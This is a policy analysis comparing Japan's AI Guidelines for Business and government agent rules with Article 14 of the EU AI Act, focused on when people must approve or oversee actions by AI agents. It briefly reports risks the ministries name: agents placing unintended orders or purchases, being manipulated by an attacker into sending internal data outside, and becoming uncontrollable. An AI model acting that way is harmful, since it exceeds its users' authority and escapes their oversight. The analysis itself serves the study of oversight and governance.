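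The clause is also written on the assumption that AI output is only a reference, which implies that somebody else decides. A company could therefore argue that the clause does not cover an agent that sends out rejections by itself, which would leave the fairness principle and its request to "consider" human intervention.

The ministries give business users one practical reason to involve people. They ask firms to publish a policy on their use of AI when its output directly affects outsiders. A firm does not necessarily have to publish one if the AI only prepares a draft and a human final decision is assured "in substance" (実質的に), although the ministries still hope it will. The words "in substance" seem to exclude rubber-stamping, but the passage gives no test for telling a real decision from a rubber stamp, so a firm could claim the exception just by having an "approve" button.

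### The clauses that fit agents

The definition of an AI agent added in version 1.2 covers the furniture agent, and the appendix has new examples. In one, an airline's agent suggests a destination, checks for seats, chooses a flight and confirms the booking. The ministries distinguish the agent from older booking assistants by this unbroken sequence. They don't mention the traveler approving the purchase, and nothing in the description treats completing it this way as a problem. However, the example is meant to show which company plays which role, so it is not advice to leave approval out.

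The ministries warn of unintended orders and deletions. They also warn that an attacker could manipulate an agent into sending internal data to outsiders, and that agents connected to other AI systems could become uncontrollable.

In a footnote to the warning about unintended orders, the ministries write that human monitoring alone may well be unable to keep up with fast interaction between AI systems as agents become more autonomous. They expect work on new safety approaches, such as AI systems that monitor each other.

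The warning applies to monitoring, not approval steps, but making an agent wait for approval has drawbacks too. If the furniture agent is bargaining with a supplier's agent that changes its price every second, a manager cannot approve each offer. The software could let the two agents bargain and hold only the final order for the manager's approval.

For AI providers, the appendix includes several measures that bear on this design:

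- Apply least privilege to both users and systems.
- Use an allowlist, so that the system can connect only to approved tools and other systems.
- Set guardrails that detect and limit harmful output.
- Build a mechanism that brings in human judgment.
- In products built on generative AI, consider designing the user interface so that a person judges the output before using it.

On the fourth item, the ministries say it is important to sort the matters that need judgment by importance and choose the right ones for a person to consider. This is useful because people can review only a limited number of matters, but the ministries do not say what makes a matter important.

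The matching advice for business users is to judge "as appropriate" (適宜) when output could cause serious effects or damage, using the mechanism for human judgment. Following this advice requires a product that has such a mechanism, but the advice does not include rejecting products that lack one.

The ministries are more specific about AI that hands control to a person under set conditions. They expect the business user to know in advance who is responsible before, during and after the handover. They also expect the user to learn from the provider when and how the handover happens, and to acquire the skills to take over. The passage concerns AI that works through "actuators". The ministries include devices that output text or predictions under this term, which usually suggests motors and engines, so the same advice could apply to an office agent that passes a difficult order to the manager.

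### "Mandatory" in December, gone by March

An earlier proposal was much stricter. Two bodies under the internal affairs ministry handled the revision, according to 総務省's *令和７年度の活動について* (2026). A committee on AI governance did most of the work, and its parent council approved the important decisions, including the content of the update. The economy ministry ran a parallel committee.

In October 2025 the governance committee's secretariat asked members what the next version of the guidelines should change, and many brought up agents. One pointed out that an agent may buy or book something without its user knowing, especially when the user runs several at once. The secretariat presented its response on 2 December in a discussion paper, *AI事業者ガイドライン更新に向けた論点* (2025), noting that version 1.1 did not define agents and mentioned their risks only briefly, in a footnote.

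The paper's table of draft measures for agents included making human approval mandatory (必須化) for high-risk operations, through a human-in-the-loop design. This would have been the clearest demand for an approval step in the guidelines, though the secretariat did not define a high-risk operation.

The final clauses for providers and business users contain no such demand. The table below compares several of the draft measures with the closest final wording.

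| Draft of December 2025 | Closest wording in version 1.2 |
|---|---|
| Make human approval mandatory for high-risk operations | Providers: build a mechanism for human judgment and select what it covers by importance. Business users: judge as appropriate where serious damage is possible |
| Apply least privilege thoroughly | Providers: set permissions at the minimum the work needs |
| Keep outside connections to a minimum and restrict links between agents | Providers: limit connected tools and systems with an allowlist |
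| Check the history of operations regularly | Business users: review logs regularly and have a system for reporting abnormal operations at once |

The final text keeps most of the technical measures largely intact. Mandatory approval changed most, because the text no longer requires any particular kind of action to wait for a person's approval. The final measures also apply to AI systems in general rather than to agents by name, which makes them broader but less specific.

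The ministries still use the word "mandatory" (必須化) in one of the appendix's goals for company management, which concerns checking how far a firm's AI systems depart from its own governance goals and dealing with the gaps. So they use their strongest language for an internal review against standards the firm has set itself, but not for a human check on a dangerous action.

Several features of the guidelines could explain the change. The first of the three basic concepts in the ministries' English summary is support for voluntary efforts, and a mandatory measure fits poorly with that. The proposal also depended on a definition of "high-risk", which nobody had supplied. One committee member had urged the secretariat to separate high-risk applications clearly from low-risk ones, but a single application can carry out operations with different levels of risk. For example, the same purchasing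 agent can place a ¥2,000 order for pens and a ¥5 million order for desks.

The word "mandatory" may also have been dropped because of the form of the document. In their March 2026 summary of the update, the two ministries record the view that a few examples of risks and countermeasures would help firms work out effective measures of their own. If the measures were meant as examples, "mandatory" would not have suited them, and it may have been removed in ordinary editing. These explanations are inferences from how the guidelines work, not the committee's own account.

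Even without penalties attached, the lost word would have given a buyer a definite question to ask a vendor: does the agent stop for approval before every high-risk operation? Under the final wording, a vendor can answer that it has a mechanism for human judgment, and the buyer has to find out what it covers.

### The furniture order under version 1.2

Suppose the furniture vendor and its customer both want to follow the guidelines. Under the guidelines, they should prevent harm to property, which arguably includes an unwanted bill for ¥500,000. How they do this is largely up to them.

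| Design question | What the ministries advise | What the firms decide |
|---|---|---|
| Does the agent stop before it pays? | Build a mechanism for human judgment | Whether to build one, and whether it covers payments |
| Which orders does it hold? | Sort matters by importance | The threshold, and whether three orders of ¥190,000 count as one |
| What can the agent reach? | Grant the minimum access the work needs | Whether the company account has a spending cap |
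| Who approves? | Someone with the necessary knowledge and skill | The person, her authority and her workload |
| What does she see? | Explanations that let her judge points settled beforehand | The facts on the screen and where they come from |
| What if she does not answer? | No specific advice | Whether the order waits, lapses or goes ahead |

A careful vendor could turn this advice into a very good approval step that holds any order over ¥200,000, adds up related orders, shows the manager the budget beside the supplier's own confirmation, and cancels the order if she does not reply within a day. Another vendor could ship an agent with narrow permissions, a log and a warning in the manual. Both could truthfully say they had consulted the guidelines and adopted measures from them.

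The guidelines do not set fixed approval tiers, although people sometimes describe them that way. Under a tiered scheme, an agent might make small purchases alone, send medium ones to a manager and leave the largest to the finance director. The clauses on human judgment contain no amounts, no ranked classes of action and no rule about who approves what. The nearest equivalent is the advice to sort matters by importance, which the guidelines leave to the firm.

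The appendix's practical examples for company management could not impose tiers either, because the ministries let each firm decide whether to adopt them. They expect firms that do to consider adapting the examples to their own circumstances.

Kobe City, one of the organizations that describe their practices in the appendix, set its own two levels of risk assessment. Its AI ordinance, which draws on the guidelines and the EU AI Act, calls for an assessment when the city plans to use AI in administrative decisions and similar work. If a use could seriously affect residents' rights or interests, the department in charge of information security policy examines it with a 48-item worksheet. For other uses, the head of the section concerned completes a simpler check sheet. Both levels apply to the use of a system as a whole, not to each action it takes, so a city with an approved agent would still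 have to decide which of the agent's actions need a person's consent.

### The checklist and the worksheet

The ministries provide a checklist and a worksheet to help companies apply the guidelines. A firm first uses the checklist to see which of the ten principles it has acted on, then uses the worksheet to plan specific measures. A second checklist covers the Hiroshima principles, a set of international principles from a G7 process for everyone involved in AI. The tools are available only in Japanese, which makes them less useful to foreign vendors selling agents in Japan.

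The checklist summarizes the main part, so it has the same weak verbs. A firm that ticks the item on human judgment may be reporting only that it considered the matter. The worksheet has more potential because firms use it to write down how they will act. The ministries advise firms to name the person responsible before they start, enter a review date and keep the sheet up to date. The furniture buyer could write that every order above ¥200,000 waits for the budget holder, that the head of purchasing is responsible for the rule, and that she will review it in six months. An engineer could implement that rule. But firms can customize the worksheet and leave out items they consider unnecessary, so the buyer could also write nothing about human judgment.

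Some readers find the guidelines hard to apply. In comments the secretariat collected in 2025, one complaint was that vague words such as "appropriate" leave people unsure what to do. Another was that the text resembles a reference manual, when readers want to know the steps to take. The secretariat proposed a plain guide to using the guidelines, a chatbot, explanatory videos and easier searching. Minoda (2026), a lawyer, wrote after version 1.2 came out that a draft handbook and a chatbot were still under consideration. Such tools can help a firm find the advice on human judgment, but the advice would still lack a threshold.

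### The next revision

The ministries call the guidelines a "living document" and published new versions in March 2025 and March 2026. Work on the next version reportedly began on 30 October 2026 and is planned to finish in March 2027. That would repeat the previous timetable, in which the secretariat gathered comments in October, presented its proposals in December and had a final text by the end of March.

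Version 1.2 leaves at least one subject open, because its footnote on fast interaction between AI systems calls for new safety approaches without describing any in detail. The secretariat also said in December 2025 that it expected the guidelines to reflect the economy ministry's work on civil liability for AI.

The ministries already advise providers to build a mechanism for human judgment. They could also say when it must operate, for example before any payment above a limit the customer has set, or before any action the agent cannot undo. For the furniture agent, this small change would matter more than another list of risks. An engineer could build the required stop, a buyer could test for it, and each firm would still choose its own limit.

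## What gives Japan's guidelines force

No Japanese authority can fine a company for ignoring the *AI Guidelines for Business*, so a company that follows them needs another reason. An inequality helps to weigh the reasons. Let C be the yearly cost of having people review what an agent does. Let p be the chance that an authority catches a company that skips the review, F the fine, and L the loss the company can expect from legal liability, lost contracts and bad publicity if nobody reviews the agent's actions. A company that looks only at its own costs will pay for review when

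C < p·F + L

Under the guidelines F is zero, so the outcome depends on whether L is larger than C. The inequality doesn't account for managers who will follow a ministry's advice because they agree with it or because it came from a ministry.

The first case is the furniture agent, with invented figures. The manager spends ten minutes on each of 120 large orders a year, or 20 hours, which costs ¥80,000 at ¥4,000 an hour. If the company must pay for whatever the agent orders, preventing a single ¥300,000 overrun covers more than three years of review. The company would want this approval step even without the guidelines.

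Suppose the same company uses an agent to reject job applicants. Reviewing 2,000 applications at five minutes each takes about 167 hours and costs about ¥670,000. Suppose also that the review would prevent 40 wrongful rejections, and that each of those applicants could otherwise win ¥1 million by proving what had happened. The company breaks even if each has a 1 in 60 chance of proving it. If the chance is only 1 in 1,000, L is ¥40,000, and the company saves money by dropping the review. When outsiders are harmed, L depends heavily on whether they can discover the harm and prove it.

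### What the AI Promotion Act adds

Japan has an AI statute, the AI Promotion Act of 2025, which came fully into force on 1 September that year. It requires the state to study cases in which improper uses of AI have harmed people's rights, and to respond with guidance, advice, information and "other necessary measures". Businesses have a duty to cooperate with government policy on AI, but the Act sets no penalty for failing to do so.

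Clifford Chance's briefing *Still no fines, still no mandates* (2026) notes that the Act does not clearly define those other measures, and suggests that a company may prefer to avoid them. That could influence firms that often deal with ministries. But engineers cannot tell from such a vague power what they should build, and officials would normally use it only after something had gone wrong.

Public naming is the measure most likely to hurt a company. When the bill went to parliament, the media reported that the government might name offenders. Clifford Chance notes that the short guidelines the government issued under the Act in December 2025, which are separate from the ministries' guidelines for business, mention neither penalties nor naming. Officials might still treat naming a company as a "necessary measure". Being named could cost a well-known shopping site more than many fines would,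 while a vendor that sells software to a few dozen businesses might lose very little.

### Negligence and directors' duties

Under Article 709 of Japan's Civil Code, someone who negligently infringes another person's rights must pay for the damage. Courts generally ask whether the defendant could have foreseen the harm and failed to take reasonable steps to avoid it. The guidelines could help a claimant on both questions. The ministries warn in version 1.2 that agents may place unintended orders, so a vendor can hardly argue that such orders were unforeseeable. They also advise providers to build a mechanism for human judgment, so the claimant can point to a precaution that was available.

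The vendor can reasonably answer that the ministries also tell firms to match their measures to the risk and say that nobody has to carry out the whole appendix. A court would have to decide between these arguments, and a firm that can't predict the ruling will find it hard to estimate L.

The economy ministry wanted its study group on civil liability to reduce this uncertainty by working out how the guidelines relate to liability. According to the minutes of the first meeting, the group planned to keep the existing concepts of negligence and causation, and a participant pointed out that courts ultimately decide what the law means. The ministry also warns in its slides that AI cases need technical expertise and may take a long time, which discourages people from suing and so lowers L.

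The slides' two example cases, one in ordinary work and one in specialist work, both involve AI that assists a person's judgment. In such cases, a court can at least ask what the person did with the AI's advice. But nobody at the company saw the furniture agent's order, so a court would have to ask whether someone should have arranged for a person to see it.

Directors may protect themselves by following the guidelines. The law firm Clifford Chance expects that following the December 2025 guidelines would count in directors' favor if an AI incident led to a dispute over their duties. This is the firm's opinion, not a ruling, but it is plausible, and the same argument should apply to the more detailed guidelines for business. But directors can defend themselves with evidence of a careful process, such as board minutes, a policy and a completed worksheet, so their duties probably lead companies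 to write policies more than to change products.

Liability works best when one company deals directly with the person it harms. In his paper for JIPDEC, 松下 describes a 2024 decision by a Canadian tribunal against Air Canada, whose chatbot gave a customer wrong information about a discount. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The decision doesn't bind Japanese courts, and the case was easy because the airline dealt directly with the customer. When one firm trains the model, another builds the agent and a third uses it, a claimant must first work out whose mistake caused the harm.

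### Contracts and sector rules

A contract can set the threshold that the guidelines lack. The furniture buyer can require the vendor to hold every order above ¥200,000 and to pay for any it fails to hold. The buyer can then enforce what was only advice. A vendor with several such customers may find it cheaper to build the hold into its standard product, which would also protect small firms that never negotiated for it.

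But small buyers often have to accept the vendor's standard terms, which may leave the buyer with the risk. People outside the contract have no say in its terms. If an employer and a vendor agree that a hiring agent needs no human review, a rejected applicant cannot use their contract to demand one.

In regulated industries, L also includes what the regulator might do. Japan's financial regulator can order a bank to improve its operations whether a clerk or an AI agent caused the problem, so a bank has more reason than a furniture buyer to keep evidence that a person was in control.

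Some sector rules require a person to be involved. 日本時事新聞 reports two examples from the documents for the government panel that considered the earphones order. When a property changes hands, a licensed real estate agent must be present for the explanation of the important terms, even if AI reads it aloud. At least two doctors must read residents' health screening images. These rules are much firmer than the guidelines' advice on human judgment, and the government is now reconsidering both.

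### The government as a customer

The state can also give the guidelines force by putting conditions on what it buys. The Digital Agency, which oversees the government's information systems, first issued rules for buying and using generative AI in May 2025. The revised version, the Digital Agency's *行政の進化と革新のための生成AIの調達・利活用に係るガイドライン* (2026), dates from 12 June 2026. National government officials must follow it, but it does not bind private suppliers directly, so officials must secure suppliers' compliance through tenders, contracts and supervision. For a vendor that wants government work, L now includes the value of the contract.

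Officials who buy or use generative AI must act on the ten principles in the guidelines for business, including the one on human judgment. This duty gives the principles more force but does not make them more precise, so officials are still required only to consider human judgment.

The agency's risk test is more concrete. Officials look at whether an error could have serious effects, who will use the system, and whether an official judges the output before anyone relies on it. A simple tool then suggests whether the project is likely to be high-risk. Each ministry's chief AI officer, a senior official, makes the final decision.

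One of the agency's examples is a system that answers incoming email. The work is minor and only one ministry uses the system, but the agency rates it high-risk because it sends replies that no official has checked. By the same logic, an agent that ordered a ministry's furniture without asking anyone would probably be high-risk too. In the EU's approach, by contrast, the area of use largely decides the category.

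Ministries must report likely high-risk projects to an advisory board and describe the risks and safeguards. A project team can avoid this work by adding a reviewer, which gives it an incentive to involve a person, but also to choose one who approves everything. The agency tells officials not to apply the test mechanically. It also mentions that a reviewer might need to be able to look up the sources behind an output easily, which would help a reviewer who lacks information but not one who lacks time.

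The agency has not yet set specific measures for agents, given the extent to which ministries actually use them, but it does place agents under the chief AI officers and the incident-reporting procedure. The June revision also covers platforms on which officials can build their own agents, and adds a reporting step for any user who builds an agent whose output nobody judges. The rules do not apply to systems that handle state secrets or other sensitive security information, so they do not cover some of the government's most serious decisions.

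Local governments are free to ignore these rules, since the agency only hopes they will refer to them where useful. Kobe, however, chose to pass a legally binding AI ordinance that covers the city and its contractors, so its 48-item assessment is mandatory. A contractor that wants to run a benefits agent for Kobe must give the city the information needed for the assessment. This gives officials a chance to require an approval step before the agent starts work.

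Residents also have rights against public bodies that job applicants lack against private employers. For example, the Administrative Procedure Act generally requires an agency to give reasons when it refuses an application. Internal affairs ministry slides from May 2026 describe plans for a guideline on using AI under this and related laws, to keep administration fair and protect people's rights. The guideline could strengthen human involvement if it makes clear that an official must understand a refusal well enough to explain it.

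### Agents on the government's own platform

On 20 October 2026 the Digital Agency began introducing agents on Gennai, a generative AI platform for about 180,000 government officials. *政府職員18万人の生成AI「源内」、AIエージェント環境の提供を開始 安全ルール「源内基準」を公表* (春夏冬, 2026) describes two tools and the safety standard the agency published with them. Agent Chat carries out several tasks from one instruction and returns files or documents. Gennai Workshop, due by about December, can chain dozens or hundreds of steps, including running commands and changing files.

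The standard gives separate duties to users, managers and the agency's developers. Users must check, judge, approve, correct, supervise or stop the AI's work at suitable stages. They may not copy output into official documents unless an official has checked it. Before an agent works on important files, users should make a backup, limit what the agent can access and check what it is about to do. In the Workshop, officials must not run a process they do not understand, and if something looks wrong, they must stop at once and report it.

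Le Fil IA's *Agents IA* (2026), an AI-written news summary in French, says the standard requires human approval for important operations and has users rate their own use at one of two risk levels. The claim about approval seems too strong. In 春夏冬's fuller account, approval is one of several things an official may do at a suitable stage, and no particular operation has to wait for it. The two levels match the agency's June rules, but under those rules the user's rating isn't final. An official who thinks a use is probably high-risk reports it to the chief AI officer, who decides. The weakness is that a use the official wrongly considers harmless may never reach that officer.

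The standard's skill requirements are uneven. An official must pass a literacy check and get a manager's confirmation to use the Workshop, but only has to accept a pop-up notice to use Agent Chat. Time is a harder problem, since nobody can examine every step of a job that has hundreds. Officials have a good motive to check the result because they keep final responsibility for it. However, the first principle for users tells them to use AI actively and not to avoid it too much, and an official with a deadline may give that principle more weight.

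春夏冬 links to a report of a plan to add rules for agents to the government's procurement guideline. Under the plan, staff would have to confirm actions that cannot be undone, such as sending money. This proposal is closer to what an engineer needs because it would tie an approval step to a recognizable kind of action, which the guidelines for business do not do. Suppliers would then have to build in that step to sell a ministry an agent that can take such actions.

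Gennai could also make review cheaper for companies. The agency plans to release the agent software in about February 2027, free for anyone to use and change, including for commercial purposes. If the release includes working permission limits, logs and stops, a small firm would not have to design its own. That would lower C, so the firm might keep a person involved even though L had not changed.

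### Who pays for an agent's order

The panel that met on 24 November 2026 could change AI liability more than any of the guidelines. It has 12 experts, led by University of Tokyo professor Joji Shishido, and aims to report as early as June 2027, according to the Jiji Press story *Japan Govt Panel Kicks Off Talks on AI Liability* (2026). Akihisa Shiozaki, the state minister for digital transformation, told the meeting he wanted a framework that would not leave a "vacuum of responsibility".

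Japanese law already covers a human representative who overspends. Under Article 99 of the Civil Code, a contract that a representative makes within her authority binds the person she represents. If she exceeds that authority, Article 110 may still bind that person when the seller had good reason to believe she had it. A furniture supplier could use Article 110 against a company whose clerk ordered too many chairs. An AI agent cannot hold legal rights or duties, so the rule doesn't apply to it directly. The panel therefore has to work out whose intention an agent's order expresses and whether the order is valid.

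The answer will affect design because whoever pays for a mistake has a reason to prevent it.

| Who bears the cost of the unwanted chairs | What that party would probably want |
|---|---|
| The company that uses the agent | An agent that holds large orders, or a spending cap on the account |
| The supplier that accepted the order | Confirmation from a person before it ships an unusual order |
| The vendor that built the agent | A hold that is on by default, or terms that pass the cost to the customer |

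Making vendors pay for mistakes would probably change the most products, since one vendor may serve thousands of companies. It would also encourage vendors to add a "confirm" button mainly to shift the blame, so the panel would need to decide how much a click counts as evidence of human review. Insurance, which is also on the panel's agenda, could weaken the case for review if it covered every mistake cheaply, but an insurer might cover large payments only if someone approved them first.

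The panel will also consider logs, ways to identify the parties, accident investigation and whether victims can use the Product Liability Act. That Act applies to physical goods, so it is hard to apply to software sold on its own. 日本時事新聞 reports that officials are particularly concerned that victims may be unable to prove causation because they cannot see how the AI reached its decision. A duty to keep good logs would help the rejected job applicant more than a new theory of contract would. This half of the panel's work is likely to strengthen human involvement, though some firms will find it cheaper to cap an agent's spending than to employ a reviewer.

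### Work that only people may do

The other half of the panel's work could let AI replace people in some of the many jobs that Japanese law reserves for qualified people, such as lawyers and tax accountants. Officials sorted the tasks in these jobs into seven types: drafting documents, judging, certifying, advising, representing, supervising and physical work. They accept that AI could take over some of these tasks, but warn that replacing people carelessly would endanger the interests these laws protect.

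How the officials' draft treats AI depends partly on who is using it. A tax accountant who drafts a return with AI still reviews it, and the officials want to encourage this kind of assistance. A company that sells the public an AI replacement for a tax accountant is likely to run into the existing restrictions. The justice ministry made a similar distinction for legal services in August 2026. Software for businesses can generally help with research, drafting and checking documents, but offering a service designed for actual or nearly unavoidable disputes may count as practicing law without a license.

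The draft principles are more favorable to automation. Under them, the government should generally use a technology when it proves at least as accurate or safe as people. People should be able to find out that AI is involved and ask for a human response or remedy when they need one. The officials also want every ministry to look for rules that require human involvement without good reason.

Some of those rules should be removed. In one city, satellite images and AI cut the staff needed to check planted farmland from about 300 people to 40, and the hours from about 2,100 to 320. The health screening proposal is harder to judge. After testing the procedure, the government may let one doctor read images with AI where the rules now require two. That doctor would still make the decision, but in the mammogram experiment described earlier, even very experienced radiologists did much worse when the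 AI was wrong. A second doctor who had not seen the AI's suggestion would be a more independent check.

Ziegler (2026), in *Japan plant umfassende Gesetzesreformen für den Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz*, reports that the government plans to cover more than 16,000 laws, regulations and rules in this review. Because the review is meant to remove legal obstacles to AI, it will probably mostly reduce human involvement. If a rule requiring a person is removed, the guidelines would still call for the firm to consider human judgment, but the firm would again be comparing C with L.

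The timetable adds to this concern. The panel plans to settle its basic approach to human-only rules in December 2026, while its work on liability continues into 2027. Changing the rules will take longer, but the government could still start removing duties to involve a person before it decides who is liable when no person was involved.

### The case for guidance, and its weak point

Speed is the best argument for Japan's approach. The Digital Agency published its standard for AI agents on the day it began to introduce them. In slides from March 2026, it told its advisory board that the technology and its uses were changing quickly and unforeseen risks might appear. It then revised the procurement guideline, just over a year after the first version. The EU, by comparison, had to pass an amending law just to change the dates on which its high-risk rules apply.

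The guidelines also let each company decide when a person must approve an AI agent's purchases. A national rule requiring approval of every purchase would waste time on small items such as pens, and a fixed limit of ¥200,000 would be too high for a small shop and too low for a hospital. A company that bears the consequences of its own mistakes has good reason to choose well.

Neither advantage helps much if firms don't follow the guidelines. The speed that lets a ministry add a safeguard also lets it drop one, as happened to mandatory approval between December 2025 and March 2026. A company also has much less reason to choose well when others bear the consequences of its mistakes.

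The rejected job applicant is the clearest example, because she may not know that an agent assessed her, cannot see how it ranked her, and may not be able to tell whether the employer, the vendor or the model's developer made the error. 松下 argues that firms that design or use agents have less motive to make them safe when nobody clearly takes responsibility for the agents' mistakes. Japan's approach therefore puts the most pressure on firms in cases like the furniture order, where they would probably act anyway, and the least pressure on them where outsiders need protection.

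Japan could narrow this gap without fining anyone. In the hiring example, review became worthwhile for the company once one in 60 wronged applicants could prove their case, instead of one in 1,000. Telling applicants about the agent, keeping its logs and letting claimants see them would all help applicants prove their cases. A fine could also make review worthwhile. If only one in 1,000 could prove their case, the company would need to expect about ¥630,000 a year in penalties, such as a 2% chance of paying ¥31.5 million. But the company would believe in that 2% chance only if an authority inspected enough hiring systems.

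## What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Under the EU AI Act, authorities will be able to inspect hiring systems and fine the companies responsible for them, which Japan's ministries cannot do. Article 14 sets the standard of human oversight that a high-risk system must meet. The European Commission's *Article 14* page reproduces the official text as of 27 July 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the high-risk rules, took effect that day but did not change the article's wording.

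### The five paragraphs

Paragraph 1 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while the systems are in use. This duty expressly includes "human-machine interface tools", so a vendor that sells an agent for screening job applicants must also design the recruiter's interface to allow effective oversight. Japan's ministries only ask AI providers to consider such a design.

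Under paragraph 2, human oversight must aim to prevent or minimize risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A recruiter who stops a discriminatory rejection serves this purpose. Financial loss is not on the list, so stopping an overpriced chair order falls outside it. The provider must consider foreseeable misuse as well as normal use. For example, an employer might let the agent reject people by itself even though the vendor built it to make recommendations.

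Paragraph 3 requires oversight to match the system's risks, level of autonomy and setting, so an agent that sends rejections should have stronger oversight than one that only drafts them. The provider can build measures into the product before selling it, when technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The hiring vendor could make the software hold every rejection until a recruiter releases it, or write in the manual that a recruiter should review rejections each evening. The manual is the weaker safeguard because the agent keeps sending rejections even if nobody follows it.

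Paragraph 4 lists what the system must enable its overseers to do. The right-hand column illustrates each item with examples, since the article prescribes no particular design.

| Ability in paragraph 4 | What it could mean for a hiring agent |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for problems | The vendor explains that the agent often misreads career breaks, and the screen shows any sudden jump in rejections |
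| Remain aware of automation bias | The vendor warns recruiters about it, and the screen shows the application before the score |
| Interpret the output correctly | The recruiter can find out what a score of 62 means |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | The recruiter can put a rejected applicant back on the shortlist |
| Intervene, or bring the system to a halt in a safe state | The stop button leaves unsent rejections unsent |

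Article 14 requires these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a provider can argue that one of them doesn't suit its product. The list covers a reviewer's power and information well and her skill in part. It leaves out her workload, so even if a vendor provides all five abilities, an employer can still give one recruiter 2,000 applications a day.

Paragraph 4 does not require an approval step either. The recruiter must be able to reverse a rejection, but she could do that after the agent has sent it. Monitoring can therefore satisfy Article 14 if it keeps the risks low enough, although data protection law separately limits fully automated decisions.

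Paragraph 5 sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that matches faces in a crowd against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This is the only approval step that Article 14 itself imposes.

The word "separately" matters a great deal. Suppose each reviewer catches 75% of false matches. If they judge independently, both miss about 6% of false matches (0.25 × 0.25). If the second reviewer copies the first, the figure stays at 25%. Independent review also rejects more correct matches. If each reviewer wrongly refuses 14% of them, about 26% fail to get both confirmations.

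Paragraph 5 also has a large exception. The two-person check does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. Two separate checks might have prevented the wrongful arrest in Detroit that Green describes, but a country could use this exception to excuse its police from making them.

### What the deployer must do

Article 14 mainly binds the provider, while Article 26 covers the organization that uses the system (the deployer). Article 26(1) requires deployers to take technical and organizational measures to use the system according to its instructions (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 26*). Deployers are therefore legally bound to follow the vendor's manual. If the instructions require a recruiter to review every rejection, the employer must arrange it.

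The deployer must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. "Support" could reasonably include enough time, which would fill the gap in Article 14, but Article 26 sets no maximum workload. The law firm Steptoe's *Obligations for Deployers of High-risk AI systems* (2024) also lists duties to monitor the system, and to suspend its use and inform the relevant parties if a risk appears.

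Some of the duties help the people affected:

- An employer must tell workers' representatives and the affected workers before it uses a high-risk system at the workplace, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page.
- A deployer must inform people when a high-risk system from the Act's list of sensitive uses makes decisions about them or helps to make them. Blue Note Logic, a compliance software firm, quotes this rule from paragraph 11.
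- Deployers must cooperate when authorities take action over a high-risk system.

The second duty would help the rejected job applicant, who under Japan's guidelines might never learn that an agent had assessed her. If she knew, she would have a reason to ask whether the agent was wrong.

### How the article reaches a product

Article 16 makes the provider responsible for meeting Article 14 and the other requirements for high-risk systems. The provider starts with risk management, identifying what could go wrong and choosing measures that reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Human oversight is one such measure, and Article 14(2) gives it a particular role where risks remain after the other measures.

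The hiring agent's vendor might identify a risk that the agent will reject parents who took several years off work. The vendor could first correct how the agent interprets career breaks, then hold any remaining rejections of this kind for a recruiter to review. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) describes a draft standard with methods for judging whether such measures reduce risk to an acceptable level. The draft covers fundamental rights as well as health and safety.

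The provider then records its choices in technical documentation, which an inspector can compare with the product. If the documentation describes a hold on certain rejections, the inspector can submit an application that should trigger it and see whether the agent stops.

Harmonised standards are meant to give engineers more detail on what to build. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write them at the European Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal lists a standard, authorities presume that a system which follows it meets the requirements the standard covers. The Commission's *General FAQ* includes human oversight among the subjects on which the Commission has requested standards.

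Before selling the system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment to check whether the system meets the Act's requirements. The provider of a hiring agent does this itself, because Article 43, which SpringLex reproduces, prescribes internal control for every area on the Act's list of sensitive uses except biometrics. Internal control does not involve a notified body (an independent organization that assesses some regulated products), so a hiring agent can reach the market without any outsider having tested its stop button.

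VDE, a German technology association, explains that providers of biometric systems can also use internal control if they have applied the relevant harmonised standards. The Commission can extend outside assessment to other areas. A provider must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification, unless it planned and documented the change in advance. This rule could often apply to agents, because a vendor that replaces the underlying model may change which actions the agent takes without asking a person first.

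National market surveillance authorities supervise systems after they go on sale. A Commission announcement, reproduced in 1848's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, dates the start of enforcement by these authorities and the Commission's AI Office to 2 August 2026, but they cannot yet enforce Article 14.

Fines for breaching the deployer's duties will be up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to Standard Intelligence, a compliance vendor. The same maximum applies to the provider's duties. In the earlier comparison of costs, the fine F is therefore large, but the chance p of paying it depends on how many systems the authorities inspect. Because providers assess most systems themselves, those inspections will often be the first outside check.

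### Standards that are still missing

The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) briefing, last updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission requested the standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and an extended one of August 2025. The delay was one reason lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules.

One standard, EN 18286, is now ready. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as covering the quality management systems of organizations that provide AI. It gained legal effect on 14 October 2026, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert. Quality management concerns how a provider organizes its work, such as who checks a design before release, so a vendor can follow the standard closely and still have to work out for itself when the hiring agent should stop.

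The standard that deals directly with Article 14 is still a draft. An earlier plan, which VDE describes, covered human oversight, logging and transparency in one document. Luxembourg's government standards list, on Portail Qualité, now shows three separate parts. DIN, Germany's standards body, published the human oversight part in August 2026 as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), and the public could comment until 7 October.

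The draft's table of contents includes several subjects that Article 14 leaves out or mentions only briefly:

- how quickly a person needs to react
- what to do when a person cannot technically intervene in real time
- overload and conflict among the people responsible for oversight
- tests for automation bias, in addition to awareness of it
- conditions on measures that the provider leaves to the deployer, including limits on the remaining risk

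These are the right subjects, because a rule on overload could protect the recruiter with 2,000 applications, and a test for automation bias would reveal much more than a warning in the manual.

The draft sorts oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. None of these is explicitly an approval step, although an alert could make the agent hold an action until someone responds. But for biometric identification, the draft has a section on technically preventing the release of unreviewed matches. The final standard may therefore specify a technical block for face matching and leave engineers more freedom in designing hiring agents.

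The Commission's guidance is also unfinished. In May 2026 it published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. It planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026). The guidelines will not be binding, and they don't explain how to comply with Article 14. The Commission intends to cover compliance in separate guidelines.

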